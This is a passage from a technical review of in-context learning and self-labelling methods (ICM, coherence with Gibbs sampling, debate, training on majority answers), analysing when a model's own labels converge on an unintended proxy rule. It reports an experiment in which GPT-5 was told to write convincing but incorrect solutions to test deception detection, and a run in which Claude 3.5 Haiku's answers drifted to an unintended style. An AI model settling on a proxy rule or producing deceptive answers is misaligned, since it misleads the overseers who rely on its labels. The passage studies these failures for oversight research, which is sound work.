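Demonstration labels can dominate a model's prediction even when it has computed the right answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on simple choices, such as whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on dogs was 0–12%, compared with 51–86% with balanced labels. On a version with four animals, accuracy fell from 78–92% to zero. These results are direct evidence that base models readily continue a degenerate labelling.

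As Liu acknowledges, the Bayesian account can explain this collapse, because eight identical labels are strong evidence for the rule "always answer cat". It can also explain why Liu found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored zero with eight "cat" labels but 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, since a single exception makes a constant rule unlikely.

The effect of position is much harder to explain. A single corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed just before the query but had no effect at the start of the prompt, so order mattered.

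Liu's main argument against the Bayesian account comes from prompts with mixed nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). Liu reasons that an ideal learner should ignore these labels, since they match no sensible task, and return to meaningful answers. Instead, the models put 42–67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This counts against a version of the theory in which every latent task is a meaningful classification. But a prior could also include documents in which a column contains arbitrary codes, and a learner with that prior would predict another code. Including such documents makes the theory compatible with Liu's result but harder to refute.

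Liu also looked inside a small Llama model, where the middle layers pointed to the correct animal almost every time and later layers replaced it with the demonstrated label. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and discard it. That seems too strong, because averaging over tasks requires computing the answer each task would give, including tasks that end up with little weight. The finding does show that a model can give a wrong answer even when it contains the information needed for the right one.

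Random labels did more harm here than in Min and colleagues' experiments. On the task with four animals, they reduced accuracy to 45–73%.

### How the network retrieves a label

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the computation in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts contained up to twelve short sentences, each followed by one of two labels. They found that the network works much like a lookup table. At each label word, it stores the label and the class of the preceding sentence. At the query, about ninety attention heads (components that move information between tokens) compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels stored with the matching ones.

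Swapping activations between nearly identical prompts confirmed this. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 2.87 nats, compared with only 0.08 nats for a different sentence of the same class.

A lookup of this kind can approximate Bayesian inference, since labels from similar examples are usually good evidence. But several details differ from the ideal calculation:

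- **Extra examples share a limited amount of attention.** One important head in the Qwen model gave a total weight of 0.18 to matching labels when there were six of them, and 0.19 when there were nine. In the theory, three more labels would add half as much evidence again.
- **Retrieval depends on repetition.** With one demonstration per class, Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% for two per class and 96% for six. A signal that some label has appeared twice switches the lookup on.
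- **Order matters in individual prompts.** Reordering the demonstrations left the average result unchanged but moved the log-odds by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts. The network has heads that counteract a preference for the latest label, but they don't remove every effect of order.
- **Some rules never take hold.** Rules based on the third letter of a word failed however many demonstrations the prompt contained. The network had no readily usable representation of the feature, which gives a concrete meaning to a prior close to zero.

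The dependence on repetition may itself be something like a learned prior. When Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, the switch appeared only if trusting labels that had not repeated hurt performance on the training data.

They also compared different words as labels. The prompts used four familiar distinctions, such as animals versus food, with twelve demonstrations each. The labels were arbitrary ("foo" and "bar"), meaningful ("animal" and "food"), or meaningful but swapped. The table gives the log-odds, in nats, of the answer consistent with the demonstrations. Half the sum of the meaningful and swapped results measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures that of word meaning.

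| Qwen3 base model | Arbitrary words | Meaningful words | Exchanged words | Influence of demonstrations | Influence of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Larger models follow swapped labels better, which reproduces the earlier finding about scale within one model family. Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. Instruction tuning the 4-billion-parameter model multiplied both influences by about 2.5.

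Word meaning seems to bias each answer separately, rather than acting as a prior that gives way to evidence. For an ideal learner, twelve exchanged labels should outweigh any moderate preference for the usual meaning, so the exchanged column should approach the meaningful one. Even in the largest model, it remains far below. Most of the bias comes from outside the lookup circuit. In self-labelling, the words "True" and "False" would therefore keep favouring their usual direction even in a prompt full of labels. That helps against a labelling that reverses every label, but not against the endorsement rule, which also uses "True" in a natural way.

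### Which predictions to trust

The theory predicts fairly well which changes help. Familiar tasks need fewer examples than unfamiliar ones. When the labels fit several rules, the model's choice between them depends largely on its existing preferences, and labels that separate the rules usually help. Meaningful label words shift the answer towards the usual reading. Most experiments agree with these predictions, although nearly all the evidence comes from short prompts and models far smaller than the current leading ones.

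The theory's numerical predictions need more caution. The modular arithmetic test by Tong and colleagues showed that an evidence rate calculated from an ideal learner is best treated as an optimistic estimate, and the matching number of labels as a rough minimum. The calculation can also underestimate a label's effect, as when one recent label outweighed seven earlier ones. The predicted exponential decline of a rival's weight is even less reliable over hundreds of examples, because attention to matching labels can stop growing and accuracy can fall in very long prompts.

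A fitted prior is useful for comparing models or wordings, but it should not be read as the share of pretraining text that came from a task. A self-labelling score can change with the order of the labels, so it is not literally the log-probability of the set. When two labellings have similar scores, recomputing both in several random orders shows whether the difference is larger than the order effects. If it isn't, the scores give no reason to prefer either labelling.

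## What does the theory predict when the model chooses the labels itself?

The identification theorems guarantee that, with enough labels, a model will identify the task that produced them. In self-labelling, the model's own guesses produce the labels, so the theorems no longer guarantee that it will identify the intended task. The formula that averages over tasks still applies, and it predicts which task the labels will follow based on the task prior, how confidently the model applies each task, and how many items it labels together.

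### Why self-chosen labels carry no outside evidence

An expert's label is evidence about the intended task because it would have been different if the designers had intended something else. The model's label would have been the same. The model computes it from the items, the wording of the prompt and its own weights, and once these are fixed, the designers' intentions have no further way to affect it. In the notation of information theory:

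```
I(intended task ; labels | items, wording, model) = 0
```

The left side measures how much information the labels would add about the intended task for someone who already had the items, the wording and the model. It stays at zero even if the model picks some labels at random, because the random draws don't depend on the intended task either. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same limit, that a model refining its own output cannot create information it doesn't already contain.

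A model can still become more certain by reading its own labels. In the earlier example, the model started with a weight of 0.3 on correctness and 0.7 on endorsement. Suppose it now labels an item on which the two tasks disagree. If it draws the label at random from its own probabilities, it chooses the professor's label with probability 0.695, which raises the weight on endorsement to 0.957. It chooses the correct label with probability 0.305, which lowers the weight on endorsement to 0.115. The expected weight on endorsement is still 0.7, as the martingale property requires. Most self-labelling methods, however, take the most probable label. The model then chooses the professor's label every time, and the weight on endorsement rises to 0.957 after one such item and 0.995 after two, although the model has learned nothing about what the designers wanted.

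If the starting weights were reversed, the most probable label would be the correct one, and the probability of the correct label on such items would rise from 0.645 towards 0.90, instead of falling from 0.305 towards 0.05 as it does with the original weights. So self-labelling can raise accuracy a lot without new information, by making the model apply one rule throughout instead of spreading probability across several. Whether it picks the right rule depends on the prior and on the inputs. A set of arithmetic problems, or the phrase "more correct", can make the correctness rule more probable before any label appears. The model must also be able to use labels in a prompt. Gadetsky and colleagues expect their method to help only where correctly labelled demonstrations would work better than none.

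### Debate, voting and training on majority answers

The same limit applies to methods in which a model answers one question repeatedly, and researchers have tested these methods more directly. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents each copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. After every round, a copy adds the answers it saw to its counts. Suppose each copy starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. Of five answers drawn from that belief, three will be right on average, so the expected counts become 9 and 6, and the belief in the right answer is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected belief stays the same however long the debate lasts.

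A majority vote changes the result by increasing the lead of the more likely answer. If five independent copies each have a 60% chance of being right on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to 32%. In tests on seven benchmarks with five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for a majority vote without debate and 73.8% for the best form of debate. The ranking was the same for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Debate improved when Choi and colleagues biased the updates towards correct answers.

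Another theory is more favourable to debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside work by Hu and others, in which debating copies infer a hidden concept from one another's answers and can, under some conditions, do better than a vote. The two results can both be right, because the martingale result assumes that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies whose answers it receives, and that assumption would fail if the copies had different information.

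Training on majority answers builds the amplification into the weights. In the idealised update that He and colleagues analyse, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. Under Bayes' rule, a label carrying 1/β nats of evidence would have the same effect, but here the increase is the same size whether the majority is right or wrong. In a related test, they rewarded a small Qwen model's confidence on 25 maths problems, training on one problem at a time. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems, and training strengthened the existing preference on the other 22. Training on six problems where the preferred answers were mostly wrong did correct the model's answers to two other problems, presumably because the general increase in confidence helped where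 the model already leaned towards the right answer.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tracked the feedback loop and found that the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell steadily before performance collapsed. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable, but that required knowing the right answers.

### Scoring the labelling that each task favours

When the model labels many items together, the averaging formula gives a score for each candidate rule. The joint probability of a labelling is the sum, over all tasks, of the task's prior multiplied by the probability that the task gives to every label in the set. Take the labelling that follows task t on every item, and let c(t) be the probability that t gives to each label it favours. The term for t is then p(t) × c(t)ⁿ. Other tasks add very little if they disagree with t often, because each disagreement makes their terms much smaller.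 Taking logarithms gives:

```
log joint score ≈ ln p(t) + n × ln c(t)
```

Because the prior counts only once and the confidence counts for every item, a rule with a low prior that the model applies confidently will overtake a rule with a higher prior that it applies less confidently, if n is large enough.

The next table uses invented numbers for the running example. This time the prior probability of correctness is ten times that of endorsement by the professor, and the remaining prior is spread thinly over other tasks. Scores are in nats, and the highest score in each column wins.

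| Task | Prior | Confidence | 10 items | 30 items | 100 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.90 | −2.66 | −4.77 | −12.15 | −22.68 | −106.97 |
| Endorsement | 0.02 | 0.97 | −4.22 | −4.83 | −6.96 | −10.00 | −34.37 |
| Always "True" | 0.001 | 0.99 | −7.01 | −7.21 | −7.91 | −8.92 | −16.96 |

Correctness has the highest score for up to 30 items, endorsement for 31 to 146, and the constant labelling from 147 onwards. Setting two scores equal gives the crossover point:

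```
n = ln(prior of the likelier task / prior of the other)
    / ln(confidence of the other task / confidence of the likelier task)

correctness and endorsement:    ln(0.2 / 0.02) / ln(0.97 / 0.90)    = 2.303 / 0.0749 = 30.7
endorsement and always "True":  ln(0.02 / 0.001) / ln(0.99 / 0.97)  = 2.996 / 0.0204 = 146.8
```

A check with swapped copies would rule out the constant labelling, as explained earlier, but endorsement would still rank first for any number of items above 30. Reducing endorsement's prior helps only modestly. Even if endorsement started 1,000 times less likely than correctness, it would overtake correctness at 93 items. Raising the model's confidence in correctness helps much more. At a confidence of 0.96, endorsement would need 223 items to overtake correctness, and above 0.97 it never would. This suggests that self-labelling should become safer as models get better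 at the intended task, provided their confidence in endorsement doesn't also rise.

These figures rest on several simplifications. The formula treats labels as independent once the task is given, but several claims about the same question are not independent, so they count as fewer labels than there are claims. It also gives every item the same confidence. Real items vary, and the score depends on the average of the logarithms of their confidences, so a few items that are very hard for the model can greatly lower the correct labelling's score. If two rules seldom disagree, their labellings are nearly the same and both rules contribute to each labelling's score, so comparing single terms is inaccurate. Finally, n is the number of items that the model scores together, which can be far smaller than the dataset.

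### Mutual predictability nearly removes the prior

Mutual predictability, the main part of ICM's score, predicts each label from all the others. Once the other labels identify a task, its weight is close to 1 whatever its prior was. Each label then contributes about ln c(t), and the total is:

```
mutual predictability ≈ n × ln c(t)
```

With 10 items this gives about −1.05 for correctness, −0.30 for endorsement and −0.10 for the constant labelling. The constant labelling already scores highest, whereas under the joint score it is still more than four nats below correctness. The approximation slightly overstates the constant labelling's score, because nine "True" labels leave some doubt about whether the rule is constant. An exact calculation, with only these three tasks and equal numbers of true and false items, gives −0.16 instead of −0.10. By the same calculation, the constant labelling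 has overtaken correctness by the eighth item, whereas under the joint score this takes 56 items.

The gap comes from the first few labels. Only the joint score includes predictions the model makes before it has seen enough to identify the task, and an unlikely rule loses most of its points on those predictions.

ICM's contradiction penalty is therefore essential, but it leaves endorsement, which outscores correctness as soon as there are enough labels to identify either rule.

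The wording of the task may have more influence than this calculation allows. In an ideal learner, the meaning of "True" affects only the prior, so mutual predictability would nearly cancel its effect. But in the experiments by Gao and Gao described earlier, word meaning still shifted each answer after twelve demonstrations. An influence that persists like this acts on c(t), so it counts for every item.

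### Coherence and Gibbs sampling

Qiu and colleagues offer the most general theory of these methods. Their central quantity is coherence, which is the log joint score measured in bits. It therefore includes the prior.

They illustrate it with two questions, about which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. The probability that the person uses mayonnaise on both is 0.3. Otherwise, the burger sauce is mustard or something else and the fries sauce is ketchup or something else, with a probability of 0.175 for each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise (0.3) is therefore less probable than mustard on burgers or ketchup on fries (0.35 each). But as a joint answer, mayonnaise on both has a coherence of −1.74 bits, higher than the −2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the answers jointly can therefore give a different result from choosing the most probable answer to each question.

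Changing the numbers shows how mutual predictability differs from coherence. Suppose the probability of mayonnaise on both is only 0.01 and the other four combinations share the rest equally. The coherence of the mayonnaise pair drops to −6.64 bits, well below the −2.01 bits of each of the others. Its mutual predictability is still zero, the highest possible value, because each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain. The other pairs score −2 bits, so mutual predictability would choose the mayonnaise pair even though it is almost never right.

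Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores should nearly agree for large sets, because further labels soon hardly change the model's predictions. In the three-task example, the scores for a given rule differ by about ln(1/prior), which is 1.6 nats for correctness and 6.9 for the constant labelling. This difference doesn't shrink as items are added, though it becomes small relative to the total. The highest-scoring labelling can therefore depend on which score is used, until differences in confidence outweigh this difference.

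To find coherent labellings, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, redrawing the label of one randomly chosen item at a time. They prove that in the long run each labelling appears with a probability proportional to 2^(β × coherence), where β is an inverse temperature. A larger β concentrates the sampling more on the most coherent labellings. The proof assumes there are no order effects of the kind described earlier, and they leave open how much error this introduces. They argue that the procedure is still meaningful without an exact joint probability, because each step uses only the model's conditional predictions.

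The theory relates several existing methods to this procedure:

- Debate between two sides is Gibbs sampling with two items, an argument for a claim and an argument against it. Each side redraws its argument after reading the other. The result is a pair of arguments that fit each other, which need not make the right side more convincing.
- Simple bootstrapping adds labels one at a time and never revises them. It matches Gibbs sampling exactly at β = 1, and the error can grow in proportion to the distance from 1. It is therefore a poor substitute at the large values of β that favour the most coherent labellings.
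- ICM searches for the highest mutual predictability, which Qiu and colleagues treat as a close relative of coherence.

A search may also fail to reach the highest-scoring labelling. If all the labels currently follow endorsement and the procedure redraws the label of an item on which the two rules disagree, it picks the correct label with a probability of about 3%, or about 0.003% with β = 3. Even if it picks the correct label, the next redraw of that item will probably reverse it, because the other labels still follow endorsement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can take very long to explore the possible labellings when β is large. The crossover points therefore describe only which labelling scores best. A search that settled on correctness while the set was small could keep it well past 31 items, and a search could also settle on endorsement too early.

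### Coherence as a short description

Coherence also measures how briefly someone could write down the labels. By a standard result in information theory, a message of probability p needs about log₂(1/p) bits, so the most coherent labelling is the one with the shortest description, given the model's expectations. In the three-task example, naming the rule takes 2.3 bits for correctness, 5.6 for endorsement and 10.0 for the constant rule. Encoding each label under that rule then takes 0.152, 0.044 and 0.014 bits, respectively. For 100 items, the totals are 17.5, 10.0 and 11.4 bits. Labels that follow no rule need about 100 bits.

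Preferring short descriptions is a well-established way to avoid fitting noise, and here it rules out almost every possible labelling. But it also favours endorsement over correctness by 7.5 bits, because reading off the professor's answers is easier than working out the sums.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence might favour a well-organised falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned a great deal, so most false but coherent sets of answers will conflict with something it has learned and score badly. This reply is good for conspiracy theories but weaker for the professor, because the endorsement labels conflict with arithmetic only if the model treats "True" as a statement about arithmetic, and the labels are accurate if it treats "True" as meaning "the professor agrees".

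They also require, as a condition for success, that the true answers be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model, though the truth need not be the most likely answer to every question. This condition is too weak to guarantee that maximising coherence will find the truth, because that requires the true answers to be more coherent than every other set. In the three-task example with 100 items, suppose that every label favoured by the correctness rule is right. The correct labelling takes 17.5 bits, while labellings drawn at random from the three tasks take about 47 on average, so the condition holds. But the endorsement labelling takes only 10.0 bits, so maximising coherence selects it instead.

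### How much the accuracy bound guarantees

The main theorems concern a setting in which some gold labels are available. Someone draws N items at random and labels them correctly, and the method then chooses labels for the whole set that fit those gold labels and are also coherent. Qiu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
accuracy ≥ 1 − √( [2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)] / N )

where  G = −2 × (coherence of the correct labelling) + log₂ e
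```

The bound improves as the correct labelling becomes more coherent under the model, which fits the idea that a good prior helps. Its numerical value can be very low, however. Take 1,000 items whose correct labels each have a probability of 0.9, with 1,000 gold labels and δ = 0.05:

```
coherence of the correct labelling = 1,000 × log₂ 0.9 = −152.0 bits
G = 304.0 + 1.4 = 305.4
accuracy ≥ 1 − √( (610.9 + 8.6) / 1,000 ) = 1 − 0.787 = 0.21
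```

The bound guarantees 21% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Because the draws can repeat, 1,000 gold labels would cover about 63% of the items. Copying those labels and guessing the rest would give about 82% accuracy on average. The theorem from which Qiu and colleagues derive the bound also supports a tighter version, which halves the shortfall from 100% and so guarantees 61%. Even that version would need about 15,500 gold labels to guarantee 90% accuracy on the 1,000 items.

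With no gold labels, N is zero and the bound doesn't apply. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining takes the place of the gold labels, which would extend the theory to pure self-labelling, but they give only a heuristic argument for this.

Their other main theorem compares possible priors. Among methods that penalise long descriptions, the guaranteed accuracy is highest for the one whose prior is closest to the process that generates the correct answers. A pretrained model is a natural choice of prior because it is trained on the largest available sample of human text. The theorem requires log₂(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure, to be much larger than the description length. For a 152-bit description, δ must be far below 1 in 10⁴⁵. If "much larger" means ten times, then with 1,000 gold labels the formula subtracts 1.74 from an accuracy that cannot exceed 1, so the theorem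 gives no guarantee.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They point out that a method can maximise a lower bound without being the best method, since someone could loosen any bound and then find the method that maximises the looser one. A method with the best worst case can also perform worse than another method on typical problems. They have not compared coherence with other penalties using equal amounts of computing, and they consider this the most important next step. The theorems are best read as a reason to use a good pretrained model as the prior, not as proof that coherent labels are true.

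### Experiments on coherence

Qiu and colleagues tested Gibbs sampling on school-level maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. In each run, the model answered 100 questions and then revised its answers over 40 rounds. Each round used a random share of the questions, with their current answers, as demonstrations, and the model answered the others again. They averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting, and later repeated the experiment with 200 additional questions that never appeared among the demonstrations.

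| Share kept as demonstrations | Final accuracy, first experiment | Final accuracy, repeat | Final accuracy on held-out questions, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.6% | 44.9% | 38.1% |
| 45% | 33.6% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 65% | 31.9% | 42.5% | 39.7% |
| 85% | 27.7% | 40.4% | 40.0% |

Accuracy started at 24.9% in the first experiment and 23.3% in the repeat. On the held-out questions, it started at about 30.5% and rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, which shows that the model's own answers made useful demonstrations. But Meta reports 44.4% for this model with a different prompt, so the model started well below what it could already do. Much of the gain may have come from settling on a good way to write out solutions.

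One detail of the method fits the crossover argument. When the model generated all its new answers using the current demonstrations, it sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers, and results varied widely between runs. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the procedure was drifting towards more coherent but less accurate answers. They therefore generated about half of the new answers using the first round's demonstrations, which contained the model's initial answers and so kept pulling later rounds back towards them.

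Another experiment tested whether a very weak model could detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and, when instructed, incorrect but convincing ones. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters then scored them in groups of about five related problems. When it scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But Qiu and colleagues found that the honest solutions gained more probability when the model read them together, even though it was far too weak to follow the mathematics.

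This is encouraging evidence that false answers can fit together less well than true ones. But the measure that worked, the gain from reading solutions together, is only one part of coherence. Deceptive solutions scored higher on the other part, which is how probable each solution is by itself. Qiu and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to deception that arises naturally or through training. They also suggest that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. The endorsement labels are a counterexample, since they remain highly predictable however many questions are added.

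In a third experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared various Qwen3 models as priors. They used each model to score the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to research questions, then compared these scores with the chatbots' ratings on a public leaderboard. Agreement with the ratings improved with model size, most for base models and least for models trained on human preferences. This is a weak reason to start from a base model, because the ratings reflect what people prefer and not what is true.

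In the last experiment, coherence favoured an unintended rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as one from somebody who had just lost a job, and revised its answers over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which barely changed. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". That emotional style began in only a quarter of the answers, so the outcome wasn't a simple majority vote. Qiu and colleagues say they chose the set-up in which the effect was clearest, and that two others gave similar but less consistent results.

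### Four predictions

The theory makes four predictions about self-labelling:

1. Self-labelling should fail on concepts that the model lacks or would not think to apply. If the intended rule has a prior close to zero, as with a private preference for poems about the sun, the model should label by some more familiar rule. Correct labels could still teach it the intended one, so the gap between gold labels and self-chosen labels should be largest here. Success on an arbitrary rule that neither the items nor the wording reveals would count strongly against the theory.
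2. Without a contradiction check or a requirement for balanced labels, the labels should tend to collapse to a single answer as the model scores more items together. This should happen with fewer items under mutual predictability than under a joint score that includes the first predictions.
3. A rival rule should win when the model can predict its labels more confidently than those of the intended task, even if the rival starts out less likely. The contradiction check should not prevent this when the rival rule is consistent too. Making the rival harder to detect, or the intended task easier for the model, should reverse the result.
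4. More unlabelled items should not cure any of these failures. They can make the model apply its chosen rule more consistently, which helps if the rule is the intended one. If it isn't, accuracy should stay low, and scoring more items together may turn a correct labelling into a wrong one.

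## How does context length limit what labels can settle?

A prompt may hold too few labels to distinguish the intended task from a close rival, the model may use a long prompt poorly, and scoring many labels together may take too much compute. These limits usually hurt when the labels are correct, because each further label normally adds evidence for the intended task, but a short prompt can be a safeguard when the model chooses the labels itself.

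### How many labels fit

Wen and colleagues fitted about 160 pairs of chatbot responses into a prompt. That would usually be enough to exclude a rival that agrees with the intended task on 95% of items, since this took 60 correct labels on average in the earlier example. Excluding a rival that agrees on 99% of items took 300. A prompt of 160 pairs would contain, on average, fewer than two on which that rival and the intended task disagree, and one prompt in five would contain none.

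Anthropic and OpenAI now list context windows of about a million tokens, which hold far more. On the same assumptions, an ideal learner needs about three disagreements on average to reach 20-to-1 odds, or nine for a 95% chance of reaching them. The table shows how rare disagreements can be while a full window still contains that many. The item lengths are round figures for illustration.

| Kind of item | Tokens per item | Items in a million tokens | Disagreement needed on average | Disagreement needed for a 95% chance |
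|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual claim | 50 | 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.045% |
| Maths problem with a solution | 250 | 4,000 | 0.075% | 0.23% |
| Pair of short responses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Pair of long responses | 4,000 | 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |

Wen and colleagues note that each item in the data for training a commercial assistant can take thousands of tokens. The last row therefore applies, and at that item length a million tokens settle little more than the 160 examples did.

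The very small percentages also assume that the model applies both rules with equal confidence. If it applies the rival rule more confidently, correct labels can favour the rival when the two rules disagree this rarely, as in the earlier calculation. In that case, a longer prompt would not help.

Related examples further reduce the number of useful labels. If a prompt contained every comparison together with its swapped copy, 160 examples would provide only 80 separate tests of whether the labels follow correctness or the professor's endorsement, because swapping a comparison flips its label under both rules.

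Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for this kind of loss. They studied a simplified transformer that predicts numerical answers from examples whose inputs are correlated with one another. When the query is unrelated to the examples, a correlated prompt works as well as a shorter prompt of independent examples:

```
effective number of examples = actual number × (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)
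```

Here ρ is the amount of noise in the answers, and k₂ measures the correlation between inputs, which is 1 for independent inputs and would be 4 if each input appeared four times. With k₂ = 4 and ρ = 0.25, 160 examples are equivalent to 47 independent ones. But Letey and colleagues also found that errors fall when the query itself is correlated with the examples. Both effects could occur in self-labelling, since a prompt may include several answers to the question the model is about to judge. Those answers can help with that question while adding little evidence about the general rule. The formula comes from linear regression with weak correlations, so its numbers do not apply directly to language.

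### How well models use long prompts

According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of many-shot prompts in 2024 and found large gains from using hundreds of demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues (2025) then found that accuracy kept rising with more examples, especially on tasks with many possible labels, and that the order of the examples mattered less in longer prompts.

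Newer work confirms this only for some tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 128 demonstrations. On classification, accuracy rose steadily as demonstrations were added, and the effect of their order stayed small. On maths and detective stories, where the demonstrations included worked reasoning, models trained to reason before answering improved, while models without a separate reasoning stage were unstable and often got worse, even at 70 billion parameters. On geometry problems, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 66% with 16 demonstrations and 73% with 128, but its score with 128 dropped to 66% when its reasoning was switched off.

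Self-labelling resembles classification in that the model gives a one-word label, but judging a maths solution also takes calculation, and methods such as ICM read the label's probability without letting the model reason first. The results on reasoning tasks may therefore be the better guide for mathematical correctness, and those on classification for simpler judgements such as sentiment.

Several studies found that gains stop long before the window is full:

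- In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), gains levelled off after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, in models that accept a million.
- *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved o3-mini by only about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini by 4.7%. A model with extra pretraining for long lists of examples gained more than 15%, so training can remove part of this limit.
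- In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), prompts with 250 to 400 demonstrations did worse than short ones on maths and science questions that the model could already answer well. The longer prompts led to more answers in the wrong format.

Accuracy can also fall as demonstrations are added. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that it rose, peaked and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), long prompts eventually did worse than a prompt with no demonstrations. In one setting, replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved for the question cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, so that the prompt was no longer than the original, restored accuracy to about 68.1%, which suggests that length caused most of the drop.

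These declines are hard to explain as Bayesian updating when the labels are correct and the model can perform the task, because an ideal learner would become steadily surer of the correct rule as it saw more examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on altered rules of arithmetic, under which ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer only about 20% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 32.7% by learning from the examples, but its accuracy dropped sharply after 128 examples.

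The usable context length also depends on the kind of learning required. *AdapShot* describes a distinction between tasks that a model can solve by finding a similar example and tasks that require it to combine all the examples. Models coped with 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but some deteriorated at 16,000 on the second. Choosing between two rules that agree on 99% of items requires combining examples, because no single similar item shows which rule is correct.

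The order of demonstrations still causes error in many settings. In *Order Matters* (2025), choosing different demonstrations changed performance only about 14% more than reordering the same ones, and 9% more on classification. Chung and colleagues found that order effects grew with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks, for both kinds of model. Self-labelling scores in long prompts therefore still need to be averaged over random orders, and a few orders may not be enough.

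Most items in a self-labelling prompt are also irrelevant to the facts of the query, even if they help to define the task. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each of four benchmarks, but accuracy on individual questions changed more. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall but 26 points on the tenth of questions where its accuracy fell most, and it improved on others. Longer irrelevant text generally made these changes larger and altered which questions they affected. The average change per question was even larger when the irrelevant text consisted of other questions and answers, which is the case closest to a self-labelling prompt.

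A stable average can thus hide many changed labels. This matters for ICM because each changed label becomes a demonstration for later ones. Two findings are more reassuring for base models. The two base models that Zhang and colleagues compared with their assistant versions were more stable than those versions, and the changes went in both directions instead of consistently favouring one answer.

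### What it costs to score labels together

The amount of computation can become prohibitive before the context window is full. To compute mutual predictability once for 160 labels, a model has to process 160 prompts of 159 demonstrations each, or about 25,000 demonstrations. A million-token window would fit 20,000 short claims. Scoring that many claims once would require processing about 400 million demonstrations, or 20 billion tokens, and ICM's search requires many scores.

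Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the number of model runs in a whole search grows with the square of the number of labels. The total amount of text grows roughly with the cube, because the prompts also get longer. Reusing the computation for text that several prompts share would reduce the total, but the model would still have to make a separate prediction for every label.

Methods that fix the number of demonstrations avoid this growth. Gadetsky and colleagues typically needed 12 hours on one high-end GPU to fine-tune a model on a text task with 16 items per prompt. Relabelling 1,000 images twice with GPT-4o and testing the result on 5,000 others cost about $200. But fixing the number of demonstrations also limits how many labels the model can process together, however large the dataset.

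### More correct labels and more self-chosen labels

The theory predicts that a longer prompt has opposite effects depending on where the labels come from. The earlier crossover example used a confidence of 0.90 in correctness and 0.97 in endorsement. If the two tasks agree on half the items, each label from an expert who makes no mistakes adds an average of 1.66 nats in favour of correctness. Each item that the model labels itself adds 0.075 nats in favour of endorsement, which is why endorsement overtook correctness at 31 items.

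A small context window can keep a correct self-labelling from being displaced by one that fits a rival task in which the model is more confident. If the model is most confident in the intended task, more items help whether the labels are correct or chosen by the model.

Joint inference offers a partial test. Gadetsky and colleagues varied N, the number of items the model considers together, in text and image classification. Accuracy rose with N for both their methods. At each N, the relabelling method's accuracy also stayed close to that achieved with correctly labelled demonstrations.

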